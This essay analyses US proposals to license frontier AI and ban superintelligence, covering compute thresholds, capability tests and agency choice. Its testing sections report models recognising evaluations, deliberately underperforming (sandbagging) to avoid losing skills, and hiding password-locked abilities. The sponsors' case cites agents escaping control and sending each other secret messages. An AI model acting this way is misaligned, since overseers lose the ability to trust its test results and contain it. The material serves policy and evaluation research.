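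The Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the article "deeply misleading" in a letter to the editor and replied that the Act explicitly exempts weather models. He is mostly right. The tiers would place no requirements on a small weather model, and a large one could use the fast track, though its developer would still have to file a form.

Chilson's argument about open-source AI is stronger than Green-Lowe's. Chilson said that open projects would have to verify and track every user and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest." Green-Lowe answered that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly, but neither point shows that an open project could get a permit. Applicants for deployment permits need plans to trace their systems, prevent misuse and shut the systems down if necessary, and a developer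 that has published its weights can do none of this. By Mowshowitz's count, a high-concern model with open weights would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment.

Unlike Chilson, Mowshowitz thinks this result is correct. He argues that if a model is dangerous enough to need a permit, letting anyone copy and modify it defeats the purpose. The Act directs officials to weigh the benefits of open source and make no automatic determinations, which seems to promise more than they could deliver. It would be more honest to prohibit open release above the third tier's boundary and defend that choice.

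They also disagreed about the emergency powers. Chilson said the head of the agency could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority, while Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. The letter did not address the chip crime or the funding.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute went further and called the Act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." A prior restraint is a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak, so his argument depends on how far building a model counts as speech. It seems stronger for published code than for a file of weights.

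Mowshowitz dismissed much of the criticism as the usual response to any AI regulation, but he accepted some of it. He thought the bill should drop a clause that would let the agency reissue a rule Congress had rejected if the agency changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20 percent. He also worried about how much would depend on the judgment of officials, who could consider an applicant's reputation and might favor established companies or punish the president's critics. He preferred more fixed requirements, so that developers could know when they had met them.

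Discretion also carries the opposite risk, which matters more for a ban. Robins noted that the Act relies heavily on senior officials who believe in its purpose. A president who thought the danger was a hoax could choose an agency head who approved nearly every application, and opponents could cite few firm limits in the text.

### The Responsible AI Act of 2025

The Center for AI Policy soon began asking for less. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, from July 2024, acknowledged a "difficult legislative environment" and concentrated on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

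The Center for AI Policy returned to licensing on April 29, 2025, with a narrower model bill, the Responsible AI Act. The new bill would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Other developers would need independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards were adequate before they could get a deployment permit. A new federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards. The bill kept liability rules and emergency powers, and added compensation for innocent parties whom the government harmed in an emergency.

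The announcement mentions no permit for training and no tier of extremely high-concern systems. These omissions make the bill easier for Congress to accept, and the changes seem to address the main complaints about the 2024 Act. The $1 billion exemption excludes small developers, private auditors take over part of the officials' work, and compensation makes the emergency powers less harsh. In *Model Legislation*, its page for legislators, the Center still described the bill as "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress, but also as something like the minimum needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival.

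This narrower scope has considerable drawbacks. If a chip costs $3 an hour to use, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million, while $1 billion buys nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost five times the threshold in S. 2938. As chips get cheaper, the same money will buy more. The agency could update the bill's technical thresholds to keep up with better training methods, but an audit before deployment would still come after the developer had built the model. The 2025 bill is probably the better starting point for regulating commercial AI, but the 2024 Act is more useful for a ban on superintelligence because it requires developers to get a permit before the training run.

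Neither version gave the Center a lasting place in the debate. In May 2025, Green-Lowe appealed publicly for donations to keep the organization going. On its page for legislators, the Center invited congressional offices to use any part of the bill, with or without crediting the Center, and offered three "bite-sized" policies to those that found the whole bill too much.

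## What would the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 do?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would prohibit superintelligence by name, which neither the senators' plans nor the Center for AI Policy's model bills would do. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

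The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain dangerous abilities that suggest superintelligence is near, and pause work on large models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is ready to regulate them. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter, the bill's version of a license, from the department.

### The permanent ban

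According to the summary of the bill text in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), a system would count as superintelligent if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither criterion mentions computing power, so the ban would apply to any model that met either one, whether small or large.

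The bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The ban on acquiring matters because model weights are easy to copy. Someone who obtained a stolen superintelligent model would break the law even if they never ran it.

The sponsors say that "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence, but courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not cover the federal government. Unless the bill defines its terms to include federal agencies, the Defense Department might argue that it could build what private companies could not. The Atomic Energy Act deliberately leaves the government that freedom, and a superintelligence ban should not do the same through a drafting oversight.

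The description based on destroying or disempowering humanity would be very hard to test directly. Evaluators would have to infer the danger from narrower abilities, such as breaking into computers or resisting shutdown. *Article II*, the definitions article of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, has a similar test but makes violations easier to prove. It presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. An American prosecutor could not rely on such a presumption, because the government must prove every element of a crime. However, a law against unlicensed training would have much the same effect.

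### How the definition changed in September

The bill's definition became narrower between the announcement and the introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. This wording was close to that of S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, which would also count a system that only equaled humans. By September 23, the sponsors' definition no longer included such systems. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of their press release, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains."

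The change could affect whether the bill bans OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, Astra matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, and the September 3 wording would have permanently banned it. The later wording would treat Astra as superintelligent only if it exceeded humans in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Otherwise, Astra might still be subject to the bill's other two layers, but OpenAI could hope to get a charter for it.

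The new wording is better, since a ban on superintelligence should not automatically cover every system that is as good as a person. But the sponsors' summaries do not specify which humans the system has to exceed, and that choice could easily matter more than the change from "match" to "exceed." A chatbot might do better than the average adult at tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history, but worse than a specialist in each. If the standard is the average adult, some current models may already be close to qualifying. If it is the best human in each field, a system could be extremely dangerous long before it qualified.

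Two other phrases in the September 3 summary are missing from the later release. The summary covered systems that could "easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Without such a rule, a developer could stop just below that level and leave its customers to do a cheap final round of training. The summary also counted "undermining" the US government as disempowering humanity, while the release includes only overthrowing it. Dropping "undermining" is sensible, because a system that wrote effective propaganda might be said to undermine the government.

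### The precursor characteristics

The bill's middle layer concerns systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three of them:

- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to give real help to someone designing them;
- the capacity to deceive humans; and
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

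The sponsors have also singled out three other abilities, which may appear in the statutory list as separate items or as parts of these:

- subverting commands to shut down;
- conducting unauthorized cyberattacks; and
- developing new AI in place of human researchers.

Casar told reporters that recursive self-improvement was a critical target of the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

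Accounts of the bill differ on how strict this layer is. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display the precursor characteristics, Tom's Guide says the bill would "restrict" certain systems, and Stan calls self-modification a warning sign. The sponsors' summary has the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence, which suggests that a developer could keep a model if it removed the precursor characteristic. That would be hard to do reliably, because training a model to refuse a task often leaves the underlying ability intact, and someone with the weights can train the refusal away.

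Many products already on sale might meet a precursor test if officials read it literally. Almost any chatbot can deceive a human, for example by bluffing at poker. A coding assistant can write the software that retrains a model, so if its own weights are public, it could help modify a copy of itself. A closed model used through a company's website normally has no access to its weights, so whether it counts as able to modify its own functions depends on whether the law considers access as well as skill. Coding assistants also help build new AI, but Casar referred to AI developing new AI "instead of humans," which might exclude tools that researchers supervise.

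Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The September 23 release says AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. The sponsors offer these facts as reasons to act quickly, but the same facts imply that some existing models would be unlawful as soon as the bill took effect. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which leaves open how many it would.

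Supporters could reasonably reply that a model that helps people make biological weapons should come off the market, however many customers it has, but that argument is much weaker for deception. The bill would be easier to defend if it set a level for each characteristic. S. 2938, for example, defines scheming as behavior intended to deceive a system's designers or operators, which excludes the poker game.

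### The pause

The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations would prevent developers from avoiding the law by switching to integer arithmetic. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, whereas changing the threshold in S. 2938 would require a new law.

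The pause would begin immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Until then, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning adapts a finished model with a short round of extra training), or deploy one that was not already released. Companies could apparently keep selling models they had released before the pause, unless either ban covered them.

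The restriction on modifying these models could make them less safe. Suppose a company discovered in the second month of the pause that its public chatbot would explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The usual remedy is to retrain the model to refuse, but the restriction would prevent this because it is fine-tuning. The company could withdraw the chatbot, or put a filter in front of it if that did not count as modifying the system. The department would have the power to order changes to a dangerous system, but during the pause it might not have the staff to issue the order. Congress could solve this with a narrow exception for safety repairs, requiring the company to report each one.

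A company might also have finished an advanced model just before the pause without releasing it. If the bill leaves the same gap for internal use as S. 2938, the company could use that model during the pause to design better training methods and test them on smaller models, which would remain legal to train. It would then have a considerable head start when large training runs were permitted again.

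### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that companies are losing control of systems they already have. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In OpenAI's case in July, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. This is evidence that developers can fail to contain their current models, which are not superintelligent, and containing more capable ones will probably be harder. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and that it threatened democratic institutions and the financial system.

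The sponsors also want to hold companies to their own promises. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development," and OpenAI that it would "halt further development," if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely and safeguards were missing. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. But each company decides for itself when that condition has been met, and it loses money if it stops. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." The bill would give the decision to government officials, who don't sell AI products.

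Some employees of the leading AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, who said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future," which does not imply that it should be permanent. A ban with no end date would still fit his view, since Congress could repeal it if researchers learned how to control such systems.

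These statements show that some people within the industry are also concerned about superintelligence, but not how many of the companies' employees agree. An employee's endorsement of the bill does not mean that the company endorses it.

### China

Opponents argue that the ban would hold the United States back while China continued. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the country was well ahead. He used the word to mean AI in general, as his executive order now requires federal agencies to do, so his remark doesn't quite address the ban. But the worry about China is widespread, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

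Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative," understood during the Cold War that he had to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the new department would work with the State Department to pursue them. The bill would also use export controls and coordination with allies to keep other countries from building superintelligence.

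The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports acting alone. Under Reagan, the United States began placing new missiles in Europe in 1983 and removed them only under a 1987 treaty that required the Soviet Union to give up its own and allow inspections. An American negotiator who had already accepted a pause would have less to offer China, though China might also be more willing to believe that the United States was serious.

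The objection that China would get ahead is fairly weak against the permanent ban but strong against a long pause. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first gains nothing, so an American ban is worth having whatever China does. But a model trained with 10²⁵ operations may be both controllable and useful for defending computer networks or designing drugs, so China could gain a real advantage if American companies stopped training such models for three years.

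Some people who take the danger seriously would start with other measures. Representative Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but said that "a more measured approach is necessary." He had earlier urged Trump and President Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

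### A pause that might never end

The pause has an exit condition but no deadline for meeting it. The department would need money from Congress, a secretary confirmed by the Senate, and a staff of specialists whom AI companies pay far more than the government does. It would then have to write its rules, which could take a year or more even without a lawsuit. Any of these steps could stall. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because Republican senators wanted to change the agency first. A similar dispute over the Department of Artificial Intelligence would keep the pause in force for three years, even though Congress had never voted for one that long.

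"Fully staffed" is also a poor legal test, since large agencies nearly always have vacancies. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could point to any unfilled post.

The opposite failure is at least as likely under a president who dislikes regulation. Such a president could appoint a secretary who hired quickly and issued a few undemanding rules, which would end the pause within months. The bill's supporters would then have a department without the careful oversight that the pause was meant to give it time to develop.

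A supporter could fairly answer that a fixed end date would be worse, because companies and their allies in Congress would only have to delay the rules until then. Congress could reduce both risks by writing minimum safety rules into the statute. If the department had not finished its own rules after, say, 18 months, the minimum rules would take effect and the pause would end. The department could add to the minimum rules but not weaken them. Congress could also replace "fully staffed" with something easier to verify, such as a confirmed secretary and a set number of qualified evaluators.

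### The loss of useful systems

Critics also expect the public to lose useful technology. Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about AI's potential to produce medical breakthroughs. Many scientific tools, including AlphaFold, would indeed fall outside the pause. But researchers also use large general-purpose models to read papers, write code and plan experiments, and the pause would freeze those models at their current level. A hospital would also have to wait to fine-tune a large model on its own records.

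The precursor ban could hold back medicine more than the pause would. Much of the knowledge needed to design a vaccine would also help someone design a pathogen, so a strict reading of "uplift" might permanently ban some of the best biological models. The department might instead allow only vetted laboratories to use such models, under security controls, but the bill would need to clearly give it that power.

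Tom's Guide predicts slower releases of more powerful tools. Most users could probably tolerate a delay of a year, but a delay of several years would be much harder to justify for models that showed no dangerous abilities.

### Status

The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Commerce Committee, where S. 2938 had already stalled. Both bills remained in committee and will expire when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress acts on them first.

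At the September launch, Sanders and Casar said that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back both chambers, which they have since done. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and original sponsor, has called for a pause, a ban and regulation of the industry to be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1." The sponsors would first have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and in doing so they could define the precursor characteristics more precisely and give the pause a workable end.

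## Which systems should need a license, and which should be banned?

A licensing law needs a trigger, a fact that brings a developer or system under the law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a compute threshold for its pause and capability triggers for its bans. Congress could also base duties on how much money a developer has or how many chips it controls. The law needs more than one trigger because a license has to apply before training, while the ban depends on abilities that nobody can measure until training is under way.

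| Trigger | What officials can check before training | What they learn only afterwards | How a developer could fall outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The planned size of the run, and whether the developer's chips could carry it out | How many operations the run really used | Split the run into stages, or use a more efficient method |
| Measured capability | Little more than a forecast from earlier models | Test scores | Train the model to do badly on the tests, or add abilities after the last one |
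| Size or spending | Revenue, and the budget for the run | The final cost | Train through a small affiliate, or leave out some of the costs |
| Chip clusters | How many chips there are, of what type, and where | What the developer did with them | Rent chips, or spread them over many small sites |

### Money and chips

A licensing trigger based on money would spare small developers, and officials could check it from a company's accounts, but spending is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 model bill would exempt anyone who spends less than $1 billion on training, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each cost a few tens of millions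 of dollars to train. Both were among the leading models of their time, yet the $1 billion exemption would have covered them.

Developers also have some choice about what counts as a cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, which covered the final training run but not earlier research and experiments. Revenue is harder to understate, but a new laboratory might have billions of dollars from investors and no customers.

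Chips are easier to find than costs, so the law could apply to anyone with at least 1,000 advanced chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster of that size would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁵ operations, so a developer with fewer chips could not finish one quickly. But most owners of large clusters are not training anything dangerous. Many are cloud companies or businesses that run finished models for customers. The law could also miss a developer that rents its chips, because it might not legally possess any.

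Senator Sanders has proposed a trigger of this kind for a different purpose. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*. According to the bill-summary site Congress.wiki, the bill would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centers until Congress passed laws on federal safety review and several other matters. A company with a finished data center could apparently keep training models there, while a company that wanted a new one just to run existing models would have to wait.

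A chip threshold would work better for registration than for licensing. If owners of large clusters also reported who rents them, the agency could check whether the training plans it received were plausible.

### Counting the operations

The six in the rule of thumb for training compute comes from the work on each token: about two operations per weight to process it (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion active parameters, another word for weights, and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

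6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The House bill's threshold of 10²⁵ covers this run, and the threshold of 10²⁶ in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, does not.

The formula counts only active parameters because many large models send each token through only some of their weights. If this model had a trillion parameters in total, using that number in the formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly place the run above both thresholds. A statute should therefore count the operations the chips perform and use the formula only to check plans in advance.

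The agency could also check a developer's declared plan against the computer time it books. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 69 days for the run above. If the developer declared only 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the House threshold, it would need the cluster for 26 days. An inspector who saw a 69-day booking would have good reason to ask about the other 43 days.

A developer could also split up the training by running 8 × 10²⁴ operations, calling the model finished, and then "updating" it twice with the same amount each time. The total is again 2.4 × 10²⁵, but no single run reaches the threshold. California's law counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as part of the original run. The U.S. Senate text of S. 2938 refers only to the computing power with which a system "was trained." A court would probably add the stages together, but a federal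 licensing law should explicitly require it.

### How many models would each threshold cover?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The 33 came from 12 developers, seven of them American, so an American licensing agency would have had few companies to deal with.

Only two models on the list had estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch called the Claude figure speculative and thought the true number was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. The list had no estimate for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two models may have been above 10²⁶.

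Both counts are almost certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 was 235, and the scenarios ranged from 61 to 528. The forecasts date from May 2025 and leave out models that never became public.

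Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much compute a training run used. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the true figure. That is accurate enough for studying trends but not for enforcing a threshold, since a model estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could easily be under a legal threshold of 10²⁵. A licensing law would have to make developers keep records of their training runs and let inspectors read them.

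### How thresholds age

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Epoch AI counted 81 models above 10²³ operations in its 2024 dataset and at least 324 by May 2025, although some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models.

Better training methods create the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold then covers too little. Suppose training a system with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations today. If that requirement falls threefold a year, it will be 10²⁵ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, in two years. If it falls sixfold a year, it will be 10²⁵ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²³. A threshold of 10²⁵ would not cover the system in either case. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would drop below that threshold in about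 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. They measured performance by how well models predict text, so the compute needed to design a pathogen or break into a network may fall at a different rate.

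The threshold should therefore rise regularly if the law is meant to cover only the largest models of the day, and fall if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability. For a superintelligence ban, raising it seems the worse mistake, because the models no longer covered would be at least as capable as the ones that first worried Congress. It would be safer to hold the threshold steady or lower it, and let the agency quickly exempt kinds of models that have proved harmless.

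### What a count of pretraining leaves out

Most of the operations in a training run have traditionally gone into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get large improvements from other stages, and a law that counted only the operations in pretraining would miss those improvements.

In **reinforcement learning**, a developer has the model attempt many problems and adjusts its weights so that successful approaches become more common. DeepSeek made R1 this way from its V3 model in January 2025, and reported that R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the cost it had reported for V3. Epoch AI believes training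 o1 probably took more than 10²⁵ operations. If so, a threshold at that level would have covered o1 but missed R1, even if it had counted the reinforcement learning.

**Distillation** means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's skill, but its count of training operations excludes those used to train the large model. Congress could add them to the small model's count. The rule would have to be limited to deliberate distillation, though, because the web is full of chatbot text and almost every new model is trained on some of it.

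**Fine-tuning** usually takes very little compute, so it is hard to regulate with a compute threshold. If the law counts all the compute ever used to train a model, a hospital that spends an afternoon adapting a large public model might need a training license. But exempting every small change would let anyone with the weights remove a safeguard without a license. A reasonable compromise would exempt small modifications unless they are meant to add or restore one of the dangerous abilities listed in the statute.

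**Computation at run time** is the hardest to fit into a threshold. A model often does better if it can write out a long chain of reasoning, make many attempts or work alongside copies of itself. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Running 1,000 copies of the model in the example above for a month, each producing 50 tokens a second, would use about 5 × 10²² operations. That is 0.2 percent of the compute used for training, so counting it would rarely push a model over the threshold. But a thousand copies working together can do things that one cannot, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An agency could address this with license conditions, such as limits on how many copies may work together and what they can connect to.

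### How reliable are capability tests?

A capability trigger avoids these problems because it applies to what the system can do, however the developer made it. But it depends on tests, which show that a model has an ability more reliably than they show that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a well-defended practice network, for example, may still be able to do it with better instructions, more time or different tools.

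A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test transcripts from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as the likelier test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Test designers can make their scenarios more realistic, but models are also getting better at detecting small signs that a scenario is artificial.

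Some models have deliberately underperformed in experiments. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems. The model normally got 99 percent right, but it got 34 percent right after reading a document that said a score above 50 percent would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. The researchers had planted the document, so the result shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but not how often this happens in practice. The developer might also want a low score, since it could lose the product if the score is high.

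Testers can partly overcome a model's attempts to hide its abilities. In 2024, researchers at Redwood Research and elsewhere trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then found that training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to bring the skill back. An agency could use the same method if it had access to the weights. But for tasks beyond any human, testers may have no good examples to train on and might be unable to grade the answers. Tests for superintelligence would therefore have to rely heavily on tasks with a clear result, such as writing a proof that a computer can check or a program that either runs or fails.

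The law can allow for some of this uncertainty. Testers should be independent of the developer and should retest a model whenever the developer retrains it or gives it better tools. A confirmed high score should count against the system permanently unless the developer can show an error in the test. A low score should allow training to continue only until the next test. The law should require developers to stop training well below the banned level, because a model can improve a lot between tests.

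### Compute for the license, capability for the ban

The law should require licenses based on how much compute a training run uses, and ban systems based on what they can do. Compute suits licensing because developers know roughly how much a run will use before they start it, and inspectors can check.

Compute would be a bad basis for the permanent ban. A compute threshold would forever prohibit large models that might turn out to be safe, and it would allow a small superintelligent one. A ban based on capability avoids both problems, and licensing would let evaluators apply it during training. In the example above, the agency might license the run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations on condition that the developer stop for tests after each 4 × 10²⁴. Evaluators would test the unfinished model five times before the run ended. Sanders and Casar seem to intend something similar, since their department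 would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle."

The most serious objection to a capability ban is that it starts to work only once the forbidden system at least partly exists. A superintelligent system would also be better than any other at recognizing a test and hiding what it can do, so the tests would be least reliable for the systems the law is meant to ban, and the ban would fail to stop them.

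Congress could set a ceiling on the size of training runs and bar the agency from licensing any run above it. Officials could apply the ceiling before training starts, without relying on tests. But it is hard to know where to set it. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that rate would lead to a run of nearly 10²⁸ operations by early 2027. A ceiling near that figure would leave present models alone and stop much larger ones, but it would become outdated like any other threshold, and nobody can say that a system trained with less compute would be safe.

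A ceiling is still worth including while the tests are this weak, but it can't replace the agency's power to refuse a license when the evidence is unclear. The objection is a strong reason not to rely on the ban alone, but it isn't a reason to change what triggers the ban, because no count of chips, dollars or operations shows whether a system is superintelligent.

The ban would also apply to models below the license threshold, but nobody would routinely test them. The agency should therefore be able to demand a test of a model of any size if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has one of the listed abilities. A published result far better than other models of the same size could achieve might be enough.

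### Who should move the line?

S. 2938 leaves its threshold to Congress, while the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the 2024 model act have officials revisit theirs every year. The main difference in practice is how outdated each threshold can become.

An ordinary agency rule might take 18 months from first proposal to final text. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will have fallen by a factor of about five when the rule takes effect, or about 15 if it falls sixfold a year. Companies could delay the rule further by suing. Adjusting the compute threshold annually limits the gap to a factor of three or six, provided the secretary can act without repeating the whole process. Leaving the threshold to Congress is much riskier, because if legislators did not change it during the seven years of S. 2938's program, the compute needed would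 fall by a factor of about 2,200, even at the threefold rate.

Congress could instead put a formula in the statute, such as one that divides the threshold by three each year. Companies would know the numbers in advance, and the threshold would fall even if a hostile secretary neglected the job. But small errors in the rate compound quickly. The 2024 estimate's range implies that the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall by a factor of 20 to 4,100 over five years. At the low end, the formula would cover many harmless models, and at the high end it would miss dangerous ones.

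An annual decision within statutory limits seems the best of these options. Each year, the secretary could publish evidence for lowering the threshold and then lower it by up to, say, tenfold. The change would take effect in 60 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution against it. Congress should have to approve any increase, because otherwise a secretary who disliked the law could end licensing by setting the threshold at 10³⁰. Requiring approval would make it slower to raise a threshold that was too low, but the agency could still exempt harmless models in the meantime.

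The definition of superintelligence should be harder to change than the license threshold. Only Congress should be able to change it, because an agency with that power could permit systems that Congress had permanently banned. The agency would still have to choose the tests for whether a system meets the definition, because tests change too quickly to be written into a statute. A weak set of tests could undermine the ban almost as easily as a weak definition. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency add tests freely but remove one only after independent experts confirmed that it no longer measured what it was supposed to.

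## Which agency should run the licensing system?

Congress will have to choose an agency for the official who adjusts the compute threshold and chooses the tests for superintelligence. It could use the Department of Commerce, which tests AI models and licenses exports, or the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, or it could create a new regulator. Commerce could probably start soonest and Energy has the best facilities, but both also work to help the AI industry grow.

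| Test | Commerce | Energy | New regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | A small AI testing center | Thousands of scientists, though few specialize in testing AI | None at first |
| Secure facilities | Few | Classified laboratories and supercomputers | Would have to borrow or build them |
| Experience of licensing | Export licenses, including for AI chips | Limited | None, unless staff move from elsewhere |
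| Duty to promote industry | Strong | Strong | None, if Congress leaves it out |
| Time to start | Months | Months for testing, longer for licensing | A year or more |
| White House direction | The president can fire the secretary at will | The same | Probably the same, whatever the statute provides |

### Commerce

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI models and writes voluntary guidelines. The Biden administration launched it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorized the center, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. A commerce secretary could therefore presumably close it without a vote in Congress.

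The department's licensing experience is in another part, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides who may export advanced chips and other sensitive goods. It handles tens of thousands of license applications a year and has its own criminal investigators. But an export license covers a shipment, and the bureau's officials have not had to judge whether a partly trained model is safe to keep training. Export licensing also shows that a government can end up selling licenses. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses.

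Several bills have proposed building on the Commerce Department. S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill available on govinfo, would have created an AI Safety Review Office within the department. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would have written the testing center into law. The center would have had to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI as well as measure and reduce the national security risks. One director, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would have been responsible for both. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, but most of its standards would have been voluntary.

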